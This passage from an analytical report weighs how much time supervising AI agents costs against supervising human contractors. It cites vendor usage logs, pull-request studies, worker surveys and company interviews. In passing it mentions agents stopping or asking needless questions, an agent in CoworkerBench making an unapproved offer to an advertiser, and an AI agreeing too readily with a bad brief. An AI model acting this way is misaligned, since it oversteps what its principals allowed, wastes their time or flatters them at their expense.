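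The agent may ask many questions without having good judgement, because Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An organisation would have to compare the agent's questions with those it should have asked to tell whether it is as useful as a careful freelancer, who might have sent the grinder firm one email about household models.

#### Fewer approvals on harder work

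Anthropic also studied nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. A complex task can have hundreds of steps, and many principals would not have the patience to approve each one. Experienced users, who approve fewer actions, may also do more of the complex work.

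Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent could reliably recognise these, a principal would need to approve only one action in 125. This would prevent mistakes like the one in *CoworkerBench*, where an agent made an unapproved offer to an advertiser. The principal would still have to check the finished work, because a reversible error does harm until someone reverses it.

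Anthropic used Claude to classify these actions and could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test. It also could not see checks that its customers made elsewhere. For example, a company may let an agent draft letters without approval but have a lawyer read them all before they go out, and the log would show no person involved. Software engineering made up almost half of the actions, so the averages may not apply to writing a market report.

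### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and credited each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

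A client and a good contractor often divide decisions in a similar way. The grinder firm's manager decides which competitors matter and leaves the freelancer to decide where to look for their prices. If agents had needed instructions at every step, writing them would have taken much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

The agent worked longer between instructions when it did more of the planning. It took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions. A principal who delegates planning writes fewer instructions but risks a finished product that answers the wrong question, like the first draft about all coffee grinders.

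#### What an expert gets from one instruction

Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the subject of the task, rather than about programming, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce.

| Per instruction | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | About 5 | About 12 |
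| Words the agent wrote | About 600 | About 3,200 |
| Time to read those words at 250 a minute | 2.4 min | 12.8 min |

The gap is much smaller after adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Each step up the scale is then associated with 9% more actions and 13% more words. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more words, compared with 140% and more than 400% in the raw figures. Most of the raw gap therefore reflects differences in tasks, tools and people rather than expertise alone.

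When an agent does more work per instruction, the supervisor also has more to check. An expert who gives half as many instructions spends less time writing them, but has to read for several minutes more after each one. Expertise reduces supervision overall only if the expert also knows which parts of the work can go unchecked, or if more of the work is correct.

There is some evidence that sessions succeed more often when the person knows the subject. Sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for people rated intermediate or higher. A session counted only if the person was judged to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices ended up with a failure and no code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject,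 and deep expertise added little.

A firm that delegates work it doesn't understand should expect to supervise it badly. This applies to contractors too, but a contractor hired for their expertise can tell the client what to ask for. A client who knows nothing about selling in Poland can hire someone who knows that market and rely partly on that person's reputation. With an agent, the same client has to judge the advice alone or pay someone else to judge it.

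The link between expertise and success is partly built into the method, because Claude judged both from the same transcript. It judged expertise by how precisely users gave directions and whether they corrected the agent. A session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic didn't observe whether anyone used the work afterwards.

People in management occupations did slightly better than software engineers on verified success in sessions that produced code. This would fit Weidmann and colleagues' finding that good leaders of people tend to be good leaders of agents. But the measure depends partly on users confirming that they got what they wanted, and managers may be more likely to say so.

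Anthropic estimated the value of each session from what similar jobs would cost on a freelance marketplace, and found that the average value rose by 27% in seven months. No freelancers did the work, so the comparison can't show how long users would have spent briefing them or checking their work.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind count

OpenAI reported in November 2026 on how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks estimated at four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

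The break-even rule for GDPval also applies here. A researcher saves time only if writing the brief and checking the result together take less time than the length of the task multiplied by the success rate. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

| Task length | Most supervision worth giving, March | Most supervision worth giving, October |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 41 min | 83 min |
| 6 hours | 47 min | 126 min |

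The limits at least doubled in seven months. Someone who needs an hour to brief and check an agent on a three-hour task could now find delegation worthwhile, whereas in March it would have wasted their time. The limits don't measure how long researchers spent on supervision, and their increase doesn't mean supervision became quicker. They are too low if a failed attempt contains something useful, and too high if some of the "completed" work is wrong.

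The kind of task matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. For a two-hour task, up to 95 minutes of supervision would be worthwhile at the first rate, but only 30 minutes at the second. A firm that applies one average success rate to every kind of task will supervise some agents more than the work is worth and delegate other work it should have kept.

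OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. Success rates would rise even without better models if the researchers have learned what agents are good at, but would understate the models' improvement if they have started handing over harder tasks.

OpenAI's researchers use so much computing that supervision may no longer make up nearly all of the cost. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), some run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. Assuming such a researcher's time costs $200 an hour, eight hours spent only on supervision would cost $1,600, or about 7% of the agents' bill. OpenAI probably pays less than the full bill because it runs its own models, and few firms would use agents this heavily for market reports.

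In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against reading this as a threefold gain in productivity. The ratio also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 19 to one, since the two companies may count helper agents and waiting time differently. OpenAI added that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, work that an agent's running time doesn't measure.

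Agents look more dependent on people in Google DeepMind's figures than in OpenAI's. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI looked at tasks of a given length that researchers had handed to agents, while Google looked at code changes in general. A one-line correction and a full rewrite both count towards the 88%, so the figure shows how often people were involved, not how long they spent.

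Both companies sell AI and have reasons to care how fast it appears to be improving. High success rates attract customers and investors, while evidence that people remain in charge can reassure regulators, so less impressive numbers may also serve the companies' interests.

### Proposed code changes from people and agents

Public software projects allow a comparison that company logs don't, because people and agents submit work to the same reviewers. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, many projects let anyone propose a change by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers can accept the change, reject it or ask for revisions.

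*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 projects to human pull requests. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agent-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the accepted agent-assisted pull requests, 54.9% needed no revision. The human ones needed revising nearly as often, and the median time to acceptance was a little over an hour for both.

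If each review took 20 minutes, the maintainers would have spent about 24 minutes per accepted change with agents and 22 without, a difference of only 9%. METR found a far larger gap when its maintainers rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed automatic tests. The difference in method explains much of this. METR's agents had one attempt and no help. On GitHub, a programmer usually directs the agent, reads the change and decides whether it is fit to submit, so the maintainer is often the second person to check it.

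*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), a larger study, found a wider gap in trust. It collected more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents were fast and their code tended to be simpler than people's, but maintainers accepted their changes less often. One developer used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years. This saved the developer time but gave reviewers far more to review at once, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

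Like Anthropic's waiting time, the time until acceptance doesn't measure how much attention a person gave the work. A maintainer may spend ten minutes on a pull request that stays open for three days, or the whole time on one accepted within an hour. Many programmers also open pull requests in projects they run themselves, where a quick acceptance may involve hardly any review. The number of revision rounds is more informative, but a round can range from fixing a spelling mistake to redesigning the whole change.

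Both studies come from university researchers, who have less to gain from a good result than a vendor does. Selection is still a problem because researchers can identify agent work only if the tool or the programmer labels it. Some of the "human" changes may therefore be unlabelled agent work, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The agents in both studies date from 2025, and current ones probably need fewer revisions.

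An outside contributor to a project resembles a contractor in that the maintainer doesn't see them work and has to decide whether to trust the finished piece. The contributor also may not know the project's unwritten rules, and the maintainer can spend longer explaining them than the change would have taken to write.

But contributors usually choose what to change, often because they use the software and have run into the problem, so the maintainer, unlike a client, spends little or nothing on specification. The maintainer can also ignore a poor contribution without paying for it, while a client who rejects a freelancer's report may have to argue about the fee and still needs a report.

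A freelancer does good work to be paid and hired again. A volunteer may do it to improve the program or to earn a good name among other programmers, and may disappear when asked for a third revision. A contributor who uses an agent can pass it the maintainer's comments and may have a new version within minutes. Another round takes the contributor little effort, but the maintainer has to read the change again each time.

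## Surveys and managers' accounts of time spent supervising AI

Office workers surveyed in the United States, Britain and Australia estimate that they spend 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, and that AI saves them about 11 hours. Surveys like this cover time that company logs don't record, but the answers are guesses from memory, and the surveys rarely include a comparable figure for time spent supervising people.

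### What the 6.4 hours consist of

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 people in December 2025 and January 2026. All worked at least 30 hours a week, mostly on a computer. Half were American, a quarter British and a quarter Australian. The researchers call the work of making AI usable "botsitting", and most of it fits the components of supervisory cost used in this report.

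| Activity | Hours a week | Closest component |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context it lacks | 2.3 | Specification |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | Checking |
| Debugging, including new prompts and changes of model | 1.7 | Correction |
| Cleaning up finished work and switching between tools | 0.2 | Correction |

Botsitting took up 37% of the time people spent with AI, which implies that they used AI for about 17 hours a week in total. They spent another 36% producing work and 27% learning the tools or building agents. Monitoring hardly appears in the list, probably because the survey covered all kinds of AI tools, including chatbots that answer in seconds and leave nothing to monitor. The 6.4 hours therefore describe office work with AI in general, and people who mainly use agents may divide their time differently.

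The institute behind the survey belongs to Glean, which sells AI software connected to its customers' internal information. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) attributes much of the lost time to lack of context, the problem its product is meant to solve. But the survey's figures suggest that better context would help only to a limited extent. Workers at organisations that supply AI with good context spent "9% less" of their AI time botsitting. For the average respondent, that would be about 35 minutes a week if it means 9% of the 6.4 hours spent botsitting, or about an hour and a half if it means nine percentage points of AI time. Some of the difference may also come from better training or easier work at those organisations.

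More botsitting doesn't necessarily mean more waste, because the term covers useful work, such as checking an important figure, as well as wasted effort, such as pasting the same background into a third chatbot because the first two gave poor answers. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who had gained least.

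#### Whether the savings are before or after supervision

Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* treats the 11 hours as a gross saving, more than half of which is lost to supervision. That would leave a net saving of 4.6 hours. But someone asked "How much time does AI save you?" may already subtract the time spent fixing its answers, in which case the net saving is the full 11 hours. Neither the article nor Glean's press release quotes the survey question.

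The 11 hours may not be a direct estimate of time. Respondents said AI automates 27% of their work output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If the researchers converted the percentage into hours, they assumed that every part of a person's output takes equally long to produce.

Errors of memory could nearly erase the gain or double it. Suppose the 11 hours are a gross saving that people overstate by a quarter, and they report only three quarters of the time they spend botsitting. They would actually save 8.8 hours and spend 8.5, a net saving of about 15 minutes a week. If they misremember by similar amounts in the other direction, the net saving is more than nine hours. Errors this large are plausible, since the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

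The sample also has a higher share of senior people, technology workers and AI users than the working population. Hinds and colleagues say their main findings hold after they adjust for these differences, but that adjustment can't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

### Rework, unchecked work and fatigue

In the same survey, 77% of workers said they had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, and 30% said they did so at least weekly. Among people who used AI for at least half of their working time, 17% did so daily, spending an average of 23 minutes each time, or nearly two hours over a five-day week.

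Some of the AI output that employees have to check comes from colleagues. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp use the term "workslop" for AI-made content that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. The recipient has to work out what is wrong with it, often without having seen the brief. If an employee sends an AI-written email to 200 colleagues and each spends ten minutes working out what it means, the firm loses about 33 hours. A survey that covers only the sender's time supervising AI will miss those hours.

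The reported hours also leave out checking that people should have done but didn't. In Hinds and colleagues' survey, 39% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, and 41% said they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain. The survey's 69% figure is less useful here because it includes everyone who used an unapproved AI tool, even if they checked the result carefully.

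Fatigue may explain some of the skipped checks. Workers who felt worn out by AI spent 43% of their AI time botsitting, compared with 34% for the rest. Debugging was the most tiring part, and people were 40% more likely to feel worn out for every additional 10% of AI time they spent on it. Because the researchers report yes-or-no outcomes as odds ratios, this is probably a 40% rise in the odds. If 30% of a group felt worn out at first, the share would rise to 37.5%, not 42%. The survey can't show whether the debugging or the fatigue came first, since tired people may also take longer to find a fault.

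People who used several agents were 1.3 times as likely to admit to at least one of the lapses behind the 69% figure, even after the researchers accounted for role, industry and how much they used AI. This fits the idea that people who oversee many agents can't pay enough attention to each one, but people who are comfortable bending rules may also be quicker to try several agents.

### How people can save a day and still spend longer directing AI

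SUCCESS's *Is AI ‘Botsitting’ Eating the Time AI Was Supposed to Save?* (2026) describes a global survey of nearly 12,000 employees. Among regular AI users, 42% said they save at least a full workday a week. Yet 47% said they now spend more time managing and directing AI than they used to spend doing the tasks themselves.

The answers may come from different people, but one person could truthfully give both. Suppose someone used to write one report a week by hand, which took four hours. With AI, the same person produces five reports a week and spends an hour directing and checking each. The five hours of supervision are more than the person used to spend writing, but writing all five reports by hand would have taken 20 hours. By that measure the person has saved 15 hours, though the firm benefits only if it wanted the other four reports.

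Work that nobody would have done without AI makes this problem worse. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, 27% of their AI-assisted work was of this kind, including optional dashboards and exploratory projects (Anthropic, 2025). Supervising this work takes time, but the work replaces no earlier task, so it saves no hours.

Most respondents in the same survey said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude, but that figure depends heavily on the word "fully". Anthropic distinguishes tasks that can be handed over with no verification from work that needs active supervision, which was most of it. In that strict sense, a task that needs a one-minute check counts the same as one that needs a full day of review. The engineers tended to delegate work whose correctness they could judge easily, so much of the remaining 80% may have needed only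 light supervision. The answers also describe models from more than a year ago.

### What 58 companies told Anthropic

For its November 2026 study, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the number that did something doesn't show how common it is across the economy. The interviews are more useful for learning where companies had trouble with supervision.

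Supervising AI often depended on experts who had reasons not to help. A company that wants AI to take over specialist work needs its specialists to write the instructions and judge the results. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports one employee saying that cooperating would be like building their own coffin. A firm can save an outside contractor's fee this way, but it may have to offer its own experts bonuses or job security in return for supervising the AI.

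Checking speed also varied widely within one company that had introduced an AI tool for approving documents. The company hoped to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. At 30 documents a day, the fast reviewers would need one hour and the slow ones more than five. Managers considered offering gift cards to speed people up. The figures don't show whether the fast reviewers missed more errors, but rewarding speed alone would encourage reviewers to check less carefully.

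Heavy AI users caused delays for other people. One casually sent the IT team seven pages of instructions written with Claude. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts relied on outdated assumptions. Contractors who use AI can cause the same problems, so a principal who hires people may still have to check AI work.

#### How companies reorganised the work

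Some companies moved employees to work that AI had made more urgent, such as reviewing code. Others combined several jobs so that one person could take a product from idea to testing, or look after a customer from first contact to later support. Combining jobs should make supervision easier, because the person who writes the brief also knows enough to check the result, and nobody has to re-explain the background at each handover.

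At one law firm, junior lawyers now review and revise AI drafts of some documents alongside senior lawyers, rather than writing the documents from scratch. A second reviewer adds to the cost, but the work gives the juniors a chance to develop the judgement they used to gain by writing. A firm that records only the current cost of checking would see this training as waste.

AI has also made it cheaper to monitor people. Some supervisors start the day with an AI-written report on each employee's workload and error rate, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down during a particular hour. Clients could use similar reports on contractors, so AI may lower the cost of monitoring both AI agents and contractors. However, the reports give people a reason to look busy, and some employees already hide how much time AI saves them. One executive found that staff hadn't disclosed saving ten hours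 a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Managers may therefore underestimate how much time AI saves.

#### Companies that dropped outside suppliers

Nine of the 58 companies had cut contracts for services such as software development, customer support and legal work, many with suppliers abroad. A financial company let go of more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. An executive at another company fired an overseas design firm because AI was faster, better and cheaper.

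These decisions are evidence that some clients expect agents to be the better deal even after counting supervision. But the executive who calls AI cheaper may be comparing the design firm's invoice with the AI bill and leaving out the time employees now spend writing prompts and rejecting bad designs. A design firm's fee also pays for its managers to brief the designers and check their work before the client sees it. A client that replaces the firm with an agent has to do that supervision itself.

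Maintenance and support can also change the result. A large law firm's operations director considered using AI to build a recruitment tracker, but decided that a commercial product at $30 to $100 a month was better than asking a recruiter to maintain software. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the feature because nobody on its support staff could help customers in all of them.

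### SaaStr's comparison of agents and people

Few published accounts give weekly hours for managing both people and agents in the same job. One comes from SaaStr, which runs events and publishes advice for software founders. It uses more than 20 agents and has published a guide for others who want to do so, which gives it an interest in presenting agents as worthwhile.

SaaStr's managers spend 15 to 20 hours a week on five agents that contact and respond to potential customers, or three to four hours per agent. They estimate that managing a human sales representative took four to six hours a week. SaaStr calls the two "roughly the same", though the midpoint for an agent (3.5 hours) is 30% lower than for a representative (five hours). SaaStr's article doesn't describe how anyone recorded the hours.

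The comparison also depends on how many representatives the five agents replace. The table applies SaaStr's weekly figures to three invented cases.

| Work of the five agents equals that of | Managing the agents | Managing the representatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 representatives | 15–20 hours | 8–12 hours |
| 4 representatives | 15–20 hours | 16–24 hours |
| 10 representatives | 15–20 hours | 40–60 hours |

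At the midpoints, the five agents save management time if they do the work of more than three and a half people. SaaStr's claims about their output conflict. It claims ten times the output for the same management time, but it also says an agent provides 168 hours a week at 70% to 80% of human quality, against 40 hours from a person. That would be only about three times the output, assuming there are enough customers to keep an agent busy all night. Counting sales or useful meetings per hour of supervision would be a better test than counting agents.

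Much of the work of managing people that SaaStr lists, including quarterly reviews and personal conflicts, applies to employees. Clients usually do less of this with freelancers, so an agent may have a smaller advantage over a contractor than over an employee.

The agent that answers sponsors needed 47 revisions before it stopped being too aggressive about prices, and SaaStr recommends at least 30 days of daily review for any new agent. People took three to six months to become fully productive and left after 18 months on average. SaaStr writes that a trained agent never leaves, though a new model version can require more testing.

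Managers also have some choice about how many hours to spend. In weeks when SaaStr's staff gave the agents more attention, response rates were 10% to 20% higher. When the staff were busy, the agents kept working but did a worse job. Customers may also have behaved differently in those busy weeks, so extra supervision may not explain the whole gain. SaaStr also sorts the agents' output by priority and files the least important part without review. Three to four hours per agent is therefore SaaStr's choice, and a firm that can't tolerate a bad email to a customer would need more.

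The managers found supervising agents less emotionally draining than supervising people but more mentally tiring. An hour spent talking with two employees might require mostly patience, while an hour with agents requires analysing output and rewriting instructions. If people can sustain fewer hours of that work in a day, comparing hours alone understates the burden of supervising agents.

### An account that points the other way

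The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson sees people as a larger burden than agents. *Why Enterprises Struggle to Adopt AI* quotes him as saying that in human teams, "the bottleneck is rarely implementation" but communication. He describes a project on which a product manager, designers and two layers of executives all want a say. One person working with agents avoids most of those discussions.

He doesn't give a figure in hours, and his example is mainly about the people assigning the work. If five managers have to agree on a brief, replacing the contractor with an agent won't make them agree sooner. Agents would reduce coordination where they replace several contractors who have to talk to each other, or where they let one manager do work that used to need five.

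Hinds and colleagues' survey offers some support for his view, since 52% of workers said AI is easier to collaborate with than their human colleagues. But work from an easy collaborator can still take a long time to check, and an AI that readily agrees with a bad brief may seem easier to work with than a colleague who objects to it. Supervising people can also take a lot of time, as the clients of offshore vendors found. The surveyed workers did not estimate how long they spend explaining work to colleagues and contractors, checking it and correcting it, so it is unclear whether 6.4 hours is more or less than they would have spent supervising people doing the same work.
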